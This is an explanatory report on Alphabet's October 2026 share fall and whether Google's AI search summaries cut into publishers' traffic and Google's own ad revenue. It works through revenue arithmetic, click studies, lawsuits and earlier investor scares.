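# "Google Zero comes for Google": AI answers, search advertising and Alphabet's stock fall of October 2026

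## How Google search earns money and what "Google Zero" means

On 29 October 2026 the main class of shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 12.6 percent, their worst day since they began trading more than 20 years earlier (Fortune, *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years*, 2026). The company lost nearly $500 billion in market value (Miller, *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout*, 2026). The next day the media critic Dan Kennedy argued in *Google Zero comes for Google* (2026) that a major reason was the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results. He thought they were now hurting Google as they had already hurt news publishers, by keeping people from clicking.

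Market value is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. If a fall of 12.6 percent comes to nearly $500 billion, investors had priced the whole company at a little under $4 trillion the evening before. No cash left Alphabet that day. A share is a claim on profits still to come, so a small change in the growth that investors expect can move its price a long way. In the simplest textbook valuation, a share that will pay $1 next year, with payments growing at a yearly rate g for ever, is worth 1/(r − g) dollars, where r is the yearly return investors demand. With r at 8 percent and g at 5 percent, that makes $33.33. Lower g to 4.6 percent and the share is worth $29.41, about 12 percent less. (The numbers are invented, and real valuations are messier.)

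Alphabet's quarterly report for July to September, published on the evening of 28 October, set off the fall. Before each quarterly report, analysts at banks and research firms publish forecasts, and the average of these is called the consensus estimate. The share price already reflects the growth investors expect, so a stock can drop even after a quarter in which revenue rose. Marketplace's *Here's why Alphabet stock plummeted today* (2026) attributed the fall to weak ad sales and to revenue below expectations. Fortune also cited worries about how much the company was spending on AI.

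### From a search to revenue

Google earns money from search by charging advertisers. Users search for free, and websites pay nothing for the ordinary links in the results. An advertiser lists keywords or lets Google's software find matching searches, and sets a bid, such as the most it will pay for one click. When someone types a matching query, Google runs an auction among the eligible advertisers while the page loads.

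Google weighs each bid together with an estimate of the ad's quality, which includes how likely the user is to click on it, so the highest bid doesn't always win. If an advertiser bids $5 for an ad that one viewer in a hundred clicks, the ad is worth at most 5 cents to Google each time it appears. A $2 bid on an ad that five viewers in a hundred click is worth up to 10 cents. The winning advertiser usually pays less than its bid, roughly the least that would have kept it ahead of the next competitor. In the standard arrangement, it pays only if the user clicks. This is called a paid click, and the average price of a paid click is the cost per click.

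Search advertising revenue is then the product of three things:

revenue = queries × paid clicks per query × cost per click

Suppose 1,000 queries lead to 50 paid clicks at $2 each. Google earns $100, or 10 cents a query. Now suppose Google adds AI answers, and people like them enough to search a fifth more, which raises queries to 1,200, but paid clicks per query fall by a fifth, from 0.05 to 0.04. Google then gets 48 paid clicks and earns $96, so revenue falls 4 percent despite the extra searches. Monetization, the revenue per query, drops from 10 cents to 8. The cost per click would have to rise to about $2.08 for Google to earn $100 again.

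It might well go up, because the three factors affect each other. When clicks get scarcer, advertisers who want the same customers may bid more for those that remain. A person who clicks after reading a long AI answer may also be closer to buying, and so worth more to a shop. But some of the extra queries will be follow-up questions that no advertiser wants to bid on. Arguments about AI and search often cite the number of clicks or queries, but neither number alone is enough to work out whether revenue will rise or fall.

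### Google's own pages and other people's

Alphabet's accounts put advertising on Google search in a line called "Search and other", which also takes in ads on some other Google-owned properties such as Gmail, Maps and Google Play. A separate line, "Google Network", covers ads that Google places on other companies' sites and apps. A newspaper might leave a space on its pages for Google to fill, for example. The advertiser pays Google, which keeps a share and passes the rest to the newspaper. (YouTube ads have a line of their own.)

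An AI answer affects the two revenue lines differently if the reader stops there. Google's help page for advertisers, *About ads and AI Overviews*, uses the example query "why is my pool green and how do I clean it". Suppose the results page shows an AI summary, an ad for a pool vacuum cleaner and an ordinary link to a newspaper's gardening column. If the reader is satisfied with the summary and never opens the column, the newspaper loses a visit and whatever its ads would have earned. Google loses its share of the revenue from any ad it would have placed beside the column, which counts as Google Network revenue. Its search revenue doesn't change, because it never charged for the link to the column.

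If the reader would otherwise have clicked on the vacuum cleaner ad, Google loses the full price of that click, this time from its "Search and other" revenue, but the lost click costs the newspaper nothing.

Kennedy described the summaries as keeping users on Google's site instead of "clicking through to a page that would serve up some ads". Taken literally, this is a loss for the newspaper, and it affects Google only through its Network revenue. Google earns money from a search ad when someone clicks it, whether or not the advertiser's page carries ads. The argument applies to Google's largest source of revenue only if it is about people no longer clicking ads on the results page.

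### AI Overviews and AI Mode

AI Overviews are summaries that Google's AI models write. They appear above the ordinary search results and link to web pages on the subject. Google brought them to users in the United States in May 2024. They don't appear on every search. Google says they typically appear for complex questions, or ones without a single right answer, where it helps to draw on several web pages.

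Ads can appear above or below an overview in all of the more than 200 markets that have the feature. Ads inside the overview are newer and more limited. In spring 2024, Google planned to test them in the United States, in a section labeled "sponsored". Its help page now lists them as available only in English and in 12 countries, including the United States, India, Canada and Nigeria. Google excludes them on sensitive subjects, including healthcare, gambling, politics and finance, an area where advertisers pay a great deal per click. Google's liaison to advertisers, Ginny Marvin, confirmed in May 2025 that the same ad can't appear both inside an overview and above or below it, as the trade site Search Engine Roundtable (2025) reported.

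To appear inside an AI overview, an ad must win the usual auction and match both the query and the overview's text. The pool question shows why Google also considers the text. The person asking has not mentioned buying anything, but the overview may suggest vacuuming the pool, and Google can then show an ad for a pool vacuum. AI answers can therefore take clicks away from ads on some searches and create space for ads on others that previously had little commercial value. It is hard to tell from outside how these effects balance, because Google gives advertisers no separate figures for ads inside overviews. Advertisers also cannot buy that position on its own or opt out of it.

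AI Mode goes further by making search conversational, more like a chatbot. The user asks a question, gets an AI-written answer with links, and can ask follow-up questions. According to PPC Land, a news site about search advertising, AI Mode began in March 2025 as an experiment for paying subscribers, opened to all users in the United States on 20 May 2025, and reached more than 40 further countries that October.

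In May 2026 Google announced in *A new era for AI Search* that users anywhere could now ask a follow-up question directly from an AI Overview and continue in AI Mode. By then AI Mode had passed one billion monthly users, its queries had more than doubled every quarter since launch, and total search queries had reached a record in the previous quarter. These figures all relate to the first factor in the revenue identity. The announcement didn't include how many ads people clicked or what advertisers paid per click.

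Google now shows ads in AI Mode, either below an answer or within it. In Google's example, someone who asks how to build a website for a small business on a tight budget gets a step-by-step guide and an ad for a website builder. The day after the May 2026 search announcement, the company presented new formats in *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026). Search Engine Roundtable describes two of them, both labeled "Sponsored". Google's Gemini model writes "Conversational Discovery" ads to fit the user's question. For example, someone who wants their home to smell like a spa gets an ad that highlights the product features relevant to that wish. "Highlighted Answers" ads accompany the lists of recommendations that AI Mode produces.

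Some advertisers took this badly. Olson (2026), in *Google's AI Shift Is Causing a Collective Freak-Out*, pointed out that such an ad might include a chat agent, so that the customer never visits the advertiser's website. That would put advertisers in a position similar to that of publishers, with the large difference that advertisers can lower their bids.

### Where "Google Zero" comes from

Nilay Patel, editor-in-chief of the technology news site The Verge and host of its podcast *Decoder*, coined the phrase "Google Zero". It refers to the point at which Google's search engine "simply stops sending traffic" to other websites, according to the definition quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review. *WTF is 'Google Zero'?*, from the trade publication Digiday, dates the term to 2024, but the idea is a little older. In The Verge's notes to *Google's Sundar Pichai on AI-powered search and the future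 of the web*, a May 2024 interview with Google's chief executive, Patel recalled that he had talked about it a lot over the previous year. He had been asking the heads of web and media companies what would happen to their businesses if their Google traffic went to zero.

"Google Zero" began as a question about how much websites depend on Google. In the *Decoder* episode of 30 May 2024, *Google Zero is here. Now what?*, Patel described the web as Google's platform, on which other people had built businesses for nearly 20 years, and asked what they would do when the platform changed its rules. According to the article version, *Google Zero is here*, sites get their visitors from Google Search, their developers build them to work in Google's Chrome browser, and Google dominates the advertising technology that turns the visits into money. That technology is Google's Network business, so by Patel's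 own account Google had a stake in the sites it was sending people to.

Other writers have loosened the definition. *Publishers race against Google Zero doomsday clock* (Axios, 2025) describes Google Zero as a world in which Google no longer distributes "meaningful" traffic to publishers, a much looser standard than no traffic at all. Digiday treats it as the point at which Google openly becomes an "answer engine" and stops being a gateway to the web. Patel later told *The New York Times*, in a remark the UCLA Anderson Review quotes, that for publishers Google Zero "is already here". He can't have meant a literal zero, since Google still sends publishers some visitors. In practice, the phrase means that Google search sends websites almost no visitors, and people also use it for the decline toward that point.

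Kennedy stretches the term further by applying it to Google itself. A publisher at Google Zero has lost its visitors, whereas Google still has its visitors and, by its own figures, they are searching more than ever. Google could instead be losing paid clicks. The publishers' loss of visitors and any loss of paid clicks at Google may have a common cause, but a fall in one is not evidence of a fall in the other.

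Publishers began to treat Google Zero as a worst case to budget for, even if it never fully arrived. In 2025 Neil Vogel, chief executive of the magazine and website publisher Dotdash Meredith, discussed his company's preparations for it with the media newsletter The Rebooting. That July, Axios reported that publishers were looking for new sources of income because they did not expect visits from chatbots to come close to replacing the lost search traffic. *Wired* was adding higher-priced subscriptions with extras such as live question-and-answer sessions and audio versions of its articles. Other publishers, according to Digiday, put more effort into newsletters and into readers who come to them directly, though none of this fully replaced what search had brought in. By September, search specialists were planning for it too. *How The Wall Street Journal is strategizing for 'Google zero'* (Guaglione,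 2025) set out the priorities of Ed Hyatt, whose job at the newspaper was to help readers find its journalism through search engines.

After Google's May 2026 redesign, one publisher's head of audience told Digiday's *Media Briefing* that the publisher no longer counted Google as a primary source of visitors. Patel interviewed Pichai again on 26 May, and PPC Land (2026) reported that they discussed whether publishers were right to plan for no search traffic at all.

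## Publishers' lost search traffic, 2024 to October 2026

Kennedy assumed that AI answers had cut publishers' traffic. He cited figures that Chartbeat, which measures website readership, gave a news outlet in March 2026. According to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026), visits from traditional search engines fell over two years by 60 percent at small publishers, 47 percent at medium-sized ones and 22 percent at large ones.

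"Small" here means 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, and "large" means more than 100,000. The data come from thousands of websites around the world that are Chartbeat customers, so they aren't a random sample of the web. The sites cover subjects like health and gardening as well as news. The two-year period began in early 2024, shortly before Google launched AI Overviews in the United States.

Each percentage is a share of a publisher group's earlier search traffic. Total page views across all the publishers fell by only 6 percent between 2024 and 2025, which Axios called normal for the year after an election. If a site gets a fifth of its page views from search and loses a third of those, its total drops by only about 7 percent. News sites also offset part of the loss with readers who came directly or moved from one page of the site to another. Page views from ChatGPT more than tripled in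 2025, but chatbots together still accounted for less than 1 percent of referrals.

Chartbeat measured a 34 percent fall in page views from Google search between December 2024 and December 2025. The University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* reports a 33 percent fall across more than 2,500 news sites in the year to November 2025, but this isn't independent confirmation because the data also came from Chartbeat. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey by Digital Content Next, a trade association of publishers, that found a smaller loss. The median member's Google search traffic over eight weeks in mid-2025 was 10 percent lower than a year earlier, and twice as many members reported declines as gains.

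DMG Media, which owns the *Daily Mail*, gave the British competition regulator a much larger figure. It said click-through rates (the share of a link's appearances that lead to a click) had fallen by as much as 89 percent in 2025 and blamed AI Overviews, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). That figure is a worst case and describes a rate, so it can't be compared with Chartbeat's totals.

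### Other reasons for traffic to fall

These counts don't show why traffic fell. A site gets fewer visitors from Google if people search less, if Google ranks other sites higher, if the news is dull, or if people see the same links and click on fewer of them. An AI summary directly affects only the last of these causes.

Business Insider, a frequently cited example, lost 55 percent of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025 and cut 21 percent of its staff, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. But most Americans could not see AI Overviews until Google launched them in May 2024, about two years into that period. Another possible cause is that people who take up chatbots make fewer web searches, according to research discussed in the same article. When a search moves to ChatGPT, the publisher loses a possible visit and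 Google loses the search.

Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles that people see without searching, also sent publishers fewer readers. Chartbeat's figures show a 15 percent decline in the year to December 2025. AI summaries above search results can't explain that decline, although Discover also has AI features.

Wikipedia provides a rough measure of how much search traffic can fall for reasons other than AI Overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, counted monthly visits from search engines to about 500,000 articles that exist in both English and German. The average English article received 4,222 such visits a month before May 2024 and 3,559 from May to December, a drop of 15.7 percent. Visits to the German versions also fell, from 624 to 557, or 10.8 percent, although Google had not yet made AI Overviews part of ordinary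 search in Germany.

The effect of the summaries is then the English decline over and above the German one:

(3,559 / 4,222) ÷ (557 / 624) ≈ 0.945

That is a loss of about 5.5 percent, or 4.8 percent with French as the comparison. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and it works only if English and German traffic would have moved in parallel without AI Overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan tested that by using a false launch date of March 2024, and found no significant drop then. They also found that the result would become doubtful if traffic in the two languages had diverged for unrelated reasons by more than about 40 percent of the largest monthly change before the launch for German, or 35 percent for French, which does not leave a very wide margin.

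The estimate also averages in searches without overviews, because only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and Google showed overviews on only some searches. If the entire loss had fallen on American readers, their search visits would have dropped by about 13 percent. The actual American drop is probably somewhat smaller, because Google extended overviews to other countries later in 2024.

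### Clicks with and without an AI summary

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, recorded the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and first published results that July. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) gives the fuller analysis, which covers 68,879 different queries. About 18 percent of searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked on a search result in 8 percent of visits to pages with an overview and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview only 1 percent of the time. They stopped browsing altogether after 26 percent of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16 percent of visits to pages without one.

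Google shows overviews for certain kinds of question, though, and people may click less on those anyway. Someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound needs one number, and before 2024 could often read it on the results page. Chapekis and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to adjust for the length and grammar of each query and for each person's habits. For the simplest queries, the odds of a click were still about half as high with an overview, and the gap narrowed as queries got longer. But the model could adjust only for what the researchers measured, and they say their data can't establish cause.

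The researchers also did not see their panelists' screens. They reloaded the results pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the original searches, and noted whether an overview appeared then. This probably put some searches in the wrong group, which would tend to make the measured difference too small.

An experiment avoids the problem of comparing different questions. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and had them install a Chrome extension. For 374 participants, chosen at random, the extension deleted every AI Overview before it appeared and moved the ordinary results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual, and the extension sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode. More than 95 percent of people in the first two groups noticed no change or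 weren't sure.

Over two weeks in January and February 2026, those two groups made 70,132 searches, about 42 percent of which triggered an overview. On these searches, people clicked an average of 0.38 ordinary links per search when they could see the overview and 0.61 when they couldn't, so the overview cut clicks by 38 percent. When people could see the overview, 72 percent of searches ended without a click to an outside website, compared with 54 percent when they couldn't. The groups behaved much the same on searches that triggered no overview, where the extension changed nothing. PPC Land reported that a revision in June 2026 put the drop in clicks at 39.8 percent.

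This is good evidence that the overviews themselves reduce clicks. Nearly all the effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where clicks were 0.32 with the overview and 0.60 without. Overviews lower down made no difference, although Google may place them there for different kinds of questions.

SparkToro, a market research firm, calculated that as many as 68 percent of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a public website, UCLA Anderson Review reported. In the experiment, about half of searches ended that way even when there was no overview, so AI can't have caused most of the 68 percent.

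Overviews reduced clicks across all searches by roughly 15 percent. Searches that triggered no overview averaged 0.63 clicks. With overviews, the average across all searches is 0.42 × 0.38 + 0.58 × 0.63, or about 0.53 clicks a search. Without them, it is 0.42 × 0.61 + 0.58 × 0.63, or about 0.62.

Chartbeat's 34 percent fall in Google search page views is more than twice that, and Google was already showing overviews in many countries when the year began. So either Chartbeat's clients lose far more from each overview than other websites do, or something else contributed. The first is possible because the experiment covered only desktop computers, and its clicks went to shops, forums and government pages as well as to publishers. AI Mode might account for some of the rest. Participants whom the extension sent there clicked through to websites much less, but so many of them dropped out or found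 ways around it that Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory.

Agarwal and Sen found no change in clicks on sponsored links. On searches that triggered an overview, people clicked on an ad about 0.02 times per search whether or not they could see the summary. If that holds generally, the summaries take visits from publishers without reducing Google's paid clicks, and Kennedy's comparison fails on this point. But ad clicks were so rare that the experiment could easily have missed a change large enough to matter to Google, and Agarwal and Sen acknowledge that these estimates are less precise. They also counted only clicks, so they could not say what advertisers paid for them.

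### Google's reply and the case against Google Zero

Google denies that it sends the web less traffic overall. *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025) is the fullest statement of its case. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote that total clicks on ordinary results had been "relatively stable" over the past year and that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning those where the user doesn't quickly go back. She accepted that people may not click after asking something like when the next full moon is, but said they make up for it by searching more and asking harder questions. She also said that some traffic is moving to forums, videos, podcasts and first-hand reviews. She dismissed reports of dramatic declines as relying on flawed methods or isolated examples, but gave no numbers.

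Reid's claim about total clicks could be true even if the experiment's findings are correct. If clicks per search fall by 15 percent, about 18 percent more searches would restore the total. Agarwal and Sen found that people with overviews did not search more than people without them over two weeks, but that is a short time for habits to change. Publishers could also lose many clicks while the total for the whole web stays stable, if other sites gain. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues that found Reddit communities got more comments and commenters after exposure to AI Overviews.

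Reid's argument that overviews improve the clicks that remain has weaker support. In an article for the competition policy site ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen reported that people who clicked through to a website stayed about as long, and left immediately about as often, whether or not Google had shown them overviews. If Reid is right, the two groups should have differed. Participants without overviews also found searching just as easy and rated the results just as highly.

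In July 2026 Nick Fox, a senior vice president at Google, said that AI features in search sent websites billions of clicks a week. *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data* (Southern, 2026) pointed out that nobody outside the company could check this. Even a correct figure would not show how many clicks the same searches would have produced without AI. On 1 December Google began to show site owners how many clicks they get from its AI features. *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found* (Wilson-Beales, 2026) noted that these reports can't show how much traffic AI has displaced either.

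Simon Owens accepts that publishers are losing search traffic but doubts that it will disappear. In *Why I don't believe in Google Zero*, published in his newsletter on the media business, he argued that many people use Google to research a subject in depth and won't be satisfied with a few sentences. He also argued that AI models depend on their sources for new material, without which they would eventually become useless.

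The evidence supports the first reason to some extent. Participants in the experiment still made 0.38 clicks per search when the page included an overview, well above zero. The second is a reason for Google to keep publishers in business, but it could do that by paying for their articles instead of sending them readers, and by 2026 it had begun to do so.

Owens also partly blames publishers, who he thinks wasted tens of billions of dollars over 20 years on content made for Google when they should have been winning subscribers and regular readers. He doubts that AI summaries and chatbots will do content creators net harm in the long run. Chartbeat's figures partly support him, since large, well-known publishers lost the least and total page views hardly fell. But small sites that relied on search for most of their readers lost the most.

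The experiment shows reasonably well that fewer people click through to other websites when Google puts an AI summary at the top of the page. It is still unknown how much of any one publisher's decline this explains. To find out, outsiders would need Google's records of how many searches, AI summaries and clicks each site had over several years.

### What publishers did

At first, publishers could not keep their pages out of AI Overviews without also leaving ordinary search, because Google used the same access for both. In mid-2025 the Independent Publishers Alliance complained to the European Commission that this was an abuse of Google's power. In the United States, Judge Amit Mehta, who had ruled that Google illegally monopolized search, declined in September 2025 to order a separate opt-out for publishers. In *No Cure Without Evidence?*, Radsch (2026) quotes his statement that he had heard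 "no testimony from a single publisher" on the subject. She argues that the experiment now supplies the evidence he lacked, too late for that case but in time for regulators in Europe, Brazil and India.

Lawsuits have so far failed. Chegg, an education company, and Penske Media, which publishes *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, each sued Google under competition law. Penske argued that AI Overviews compete unfairly with the sites they draw on (Columbia Journalism Review). Mehta dismissed both cases in an order dated 30 September 2026. He found that the claims rested on an "expectation" and not on any agreement with Google (Rao, 2026, *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*), but acknowledged that publishers had suffered harm (Montti, 2026, *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims*). Proof that AI summaries take away clicks might not have changed the outcome, because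 the dispute was about what competition law forbids.

In June 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews without losing their place in ordinary search, and Google said it would offer the choice worldwide, according to *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026). By late July Google was testing the controls.

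Opting out is not very attractive for a single publisher. If one newspaper withdraws, Google can write the summary from other sites and still place it above the newspaper's link, as Agarwal and Sen point out. The newspaper also loses any visits from the summary's links, which brought about 8 percent of all clicks in their data. That share may vary a lot. Southern (2026) reported in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* that one site opting out as a test put its own share at 21 percent, though its ordinary listings may then have picked up some extra clicks. Some publishers, including the *Daily Mail*, decided to wait for Google's click data before trying the opt-out. Google had to give British publishers those data by 3 December, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out*.

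By October 2026 about 400 other publishers had joined a pilot program in which Google pays to license news for its AI products, among them *The Washington Post*, CNN and the *Financial Times*. Google was reportedly also testing payments for material that appears in AI Overviews and AI Mode. *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that publishers with new Google deals could not opt out of AI indexing.

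Condé Nast had teams forecast what its business would look like with no search traffic, according to Digiday's *Publishers brace themselves for the zero-click era amid Google's AI search overhaul*. Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026 and gave the "decimation of search traffic" as the reason.

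## What investors believed about AI and Google search, 2023 to September 2026

In the years before October 2026, investors worried that AI could hurt Google search in two ways. People might take their questions to another company's chatbot, leaving Google with fewer queries, or they might stay with Google but get AI answers that earned less from advertising than a page of links. Kennedy's argument concerns Google's own answers, and analysts had made a version of it as early as June 2023.

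### The Bard error and the first downgrades

On 8 February 2023 Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after Bard, Google's new rival to ChatGPT, made a mistake in an advertisement. Coulter and Bensinger, in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, reported for Reuters that Bard had credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. A European telescope took that picture in 2004. The shares fell as much as 9 percent during the day, and ended it nearly 8 percent down, according to Zee Business' *Google shares crash nearly 8% after AI chatbot Bard gives wrong answer*.

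Investors saw the astronomy error, together with two other events, as a sign that Google had fallen behind, even though the error itself did not reduce Google's advertising. Google gave a presentation the same day without saying when or how it would put Bard into search, and Microsoft had shown a version of Bing with ChatGPT functions the day before. King Lip, the chief strategist at a firm that owned shares in both companies, told Reuters that people were starting to ask whether Microsoft could threaten Google's main business, but he thought the concern might be overblown.

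He was right about Bing, whose share of the search market rose only from about 3 percent to 3.9 percent over the next two years or so, while Google's fell from about 93 percent to just under 90. Alphabet's shares regained their loss within a few months.

By then some analysts thought Google was adding AI to search too quickly. The investment bank UBS and the research firm Bernstein downgraded the stock in the last week of June 2023 (Pastis, 2023, *Alphabet’s stock got downgraded twice in two days because of A.I.’s threat*). UBS quoted a former Google advertising executive who expected someone to find a way to put sponsored links into AI answers, but thought users would click on them much less than on ads beside the traditional ten blue links. Mark Shmulik of Bernstein wrote that Alphabet had gone "from too slow to too fast in AI" and warned that ad prices could suffer for a while.

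Kennedy made a similar argument three years later, but UBS's version is more precise because it is about clicks on Google's own ads. UBS also thought Google would solve the problem in time. Analysts at Bank of America, who recommended buying the stock, expected people to use AI in addition to ordinary search. Alphabet's shares fell a little more than 3 percent that week.

### Apple's testimony in May 2025

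The next big scare was again about losing queries. On 7 May 2025 Eddy Cue, Apple's head of services, testified in the US government's competition case against Google that searches in Apple's Safari browser had declined in April for the first time in more than two decades. He blamed AI tools. Google is Safari's default search engine. Alphabet's shares closed 7.5 percent lower at $152.80, a loss of about $140 billion, according to Vasant (2025), in *Apple exec testimony on search volume drop hurts Google stock price*.

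Google replied that its total queries were still growing, including those from Apple devices. Both statements can be true, because iPhone owners can also search in Google's own app or in Chrome. Kahn's *An Apple exec suggested AI chatbots were eroding Google's search business* cited outside estimates that Google searches had grown by more than 20 percent in 2024, when ChatGPT had about 1 percent as much traffic as Google.

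In *Alphabet*, Khan (2025) of the investment research firm Morningstar called the market's reaction overblown. He noted that Cue had also said Apple was considering a redesign of Safari that would end its search partnership with Google. Investors may therefore have sold partly because Google could lose Apple as a partner, which would have hurt Google even if nobody used chatbots.

Alphabet's report for the first quarter of 2025 contained better evidence for the worry about Google's own AI answers. "Search and other" revenue grew 10 percent, PPC Land reported, but Kahn pointed out that paid clicks grew only 2 percent, down from 5 percent throughout 2024. Revenue per paid click must therefore have risen about 8 percent (1.10 ÷ 1.02), so most of the revenue growth came from higher prices. Doug Anmuth, an analyst at JPMorgan, thought AI Overviews were partly responsible for the slowdown in clicks,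 because pages with an overview probably carried fewer ads and more relevant ordinary results.

Vidhya Srinivasan, the head of Google's ads business, also believed AI would eventually take revenue from search, according to April 2025 testimony by Sissie Hsiao, who had run the launch of Google's Gemini chatbot. "The writing is on the wall", Srinivasan said in October 2024, according to meeting notes that came out at the trial. She wanted ads in Gemini's answers as soon as possible to make up for the loss. Her forecast was about generative AI in general, and Google had not yet published any measurement of such a loss.

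### Search revenue speeds up

The forecast did not come true over the following year. Alphabet's search revenue again grew by double digits in the second quarter of 2025, and then growth accelerated. The figures below come from Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) and *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), and for the last quarter from PPC Land. Percentages are changes from a year earlier.

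| Quarter | Search and other | Change | Google Network, change | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $56.6bn | +15% | −3% | $24.0bn | $24.5bn |
| October–December 2025 | $63.1bn | +17% | −2% | $27.9bn | $24.6bn |
| January–March 2026 | $60.4bn | +19% | −4% | $35.7bn | $10.1bn |
| April–June 2026 | $63.3bn | +17% | −1% | $44.9bn | −$5.9bn |

Paid clicks recovered too. In the third quarter of 2025, paid clicks and the cost per click each rose 7 percent, which together account for almost all of the 15 percent growth (1.07 × 1.07 ≈ 1.145). AI Overviews had more than two billion users by then, so their wide use clearly did not stop total ad clicks from growing. They may still have reduced paid clicks per query. Google said that queries were growing faster than before but did not give the growth rate. If queries grew by more than 7 percent, there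 were fewer paid clicks per query than a year earlier.

Currency effects inflated search's 19 percent growth in early 2026. A weaker dollar raised the dollar value of Alphabet's foreign revenue, which added about three percentage points to the whole company's growth that quarter, compared with about one point in the quarters before and after. If search benefited as much as the rest of the company, its growth without currency effects was roughly 16 percent in all three quarters. Its growth had therefore probably stopped accelerating by the end of 2025, though it was still very high for a business of that size.

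Google Network revenue, which depends partly on visits to publishers' pages, fell in every quarter. In the second quarter of 2026 it was $51 million lower than a year earlier, while "Search and other" revenue was $9.1 billion higher.

After one of the 2025 quarterly reports, AdExchanger, an advertising technology trade publication, described a general concern in the market that publishers' falling traffic and earnings were an early sign of a slowdown at Google. It concluded that Google's shareholders could set the concern aside for the time being.

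On 17 November 2025 Alphabet's shares reached a record $293.95, nearly double their price after Cue's testimony. Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, had just disclosed a $4.34 billion stake in the company (Jain, 2025, *Rosenblatt Analyst Says Long-Term Risks To Google Search Underpin His Caution*). Investors were also attracted by Google Cloud, which rents computing power and AI models to other companies. Its revenue grew 34 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and 82 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

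### What executives said about revenue from AI answers

Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, took most of the questions about how much AI answers earned. In April 2025 he said AI Overviews earned money at about the same rate as traditional search. An analyst from JPMorgan asked what that meant for click-through rates and for conversions, the sales or sign-ups that follow a click. According to Search Engine Land, a search marketing trade site, he replied, "I don't think this is the moment to go into the details".

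That October Anmuth asked about clicks per query, conversion rates and prices in the AI formats. Schindler repeated that, with the ads Google was then showing around and inside the overviews, "overall, we see the monetization at approximately the same rate". He said paid clicks and cost per click had each risen 7 percent, but those figures covered all of "Search and other", not the AI formats alone.

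He seems to have meant that a search with an AI Overview earned Google about as much as a similar search without one. He didn't explain how Google chose the searches to compare. His statement also describes an average across searches, most of which never carried much advertising. Analysts on these calls put the historical share of Google queries that are commercial, or that carry ads, at about 20 percent. This would explain how Schindler's statement could be true even though Agarwal and Sen measured a large drop in publishers' clicks.

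It also means the comparison could get worse as Google shows overviews on more searches by people who want to buy something. In April 2026 Schindler did not repeat the claim that searches with overviews made money at about the same rate as those without. By July Google was showing overviews on more shopping searches, and he described monetization on searches with overviews as encouraging, PPC Land reported. "Encouraging" could mean a higher, equal or slightly lower rate, so investors knew less about the rate in the summer of 2026 than in October 2025.

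Schindler made no such claim for AI Mode on the October 2025 call. Google was still testing ads there, and he said it was "really too early to tell" what effect the longer queries had. In February 2026 he said the company was "in the early stages of experimenting with AI Mode monetization". In April he said it was "reinventing ads for this new era", but again didn't say how much the ads earned.

The effect of AI Mode on revenue depends on whether people use it for extra searches or in place of ordinary ones. Suppose an ordinary query earns Google 10 cents and an AI Mode query earns 4 cents (Google has published neither figure). A hundred ordinary queries earn $10. If people add 20 AI Mode queries, Google earns $10.80. If they replace 20 of the ordinary queries with AI Mode, it earns $8.80. Revenue per query falls in both cases, but total revenue falls only when AI Mode replaces ordinary queries.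 Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that AI Mode was increasing the total number of queries, which supports the case for extra searches but doesn't rule out some replacement.

AI answers also cost more to produce than a list of links, so they could reduce profit even if revenue did not fall. But in April 2026 Pichai said that the cost of Google's main AI responses in search had fallen by more than 30 percent since the company moved them to its Gemini 3 model. In July he said that AI Mode responses were cheaper to produce than at any time since launch.

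### Ads in AI answers up to September 2026

Google was quicker to put ads into AI Overviews than into AI Mode. In October 2025, about a year and a half after Google announced the first US test, Schindler said the company was extending ads in AI Overviews to more countries, in English, on computers and phones.

Google introduced ads in AI Mode through a series of experiments. In January 2026 it opened a pilot called Direct Offers, which lets retailers show special offers to people who appear ready to buy. Gap, L'Oréal and the pet-supplies retailer Chewy were among the first to take part. Google was testing ads below the AI response in February and, in April, a format that shows which shops sell the products AI Mode has recommended. The "Highlighted Answers" and "Conversational Discovery" formats followed on 20 May, and by July PPC Land reported that text ads in AI Mode could carry extra links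 chosen to fit the conversation. IHG Hotels & Resorts was about to join Direct Offers, which would extend the pilot to travel planning. The Gemini app, Google's separate chatbot, still had no ads in April, and Schindler said the company was "not rushing anything".

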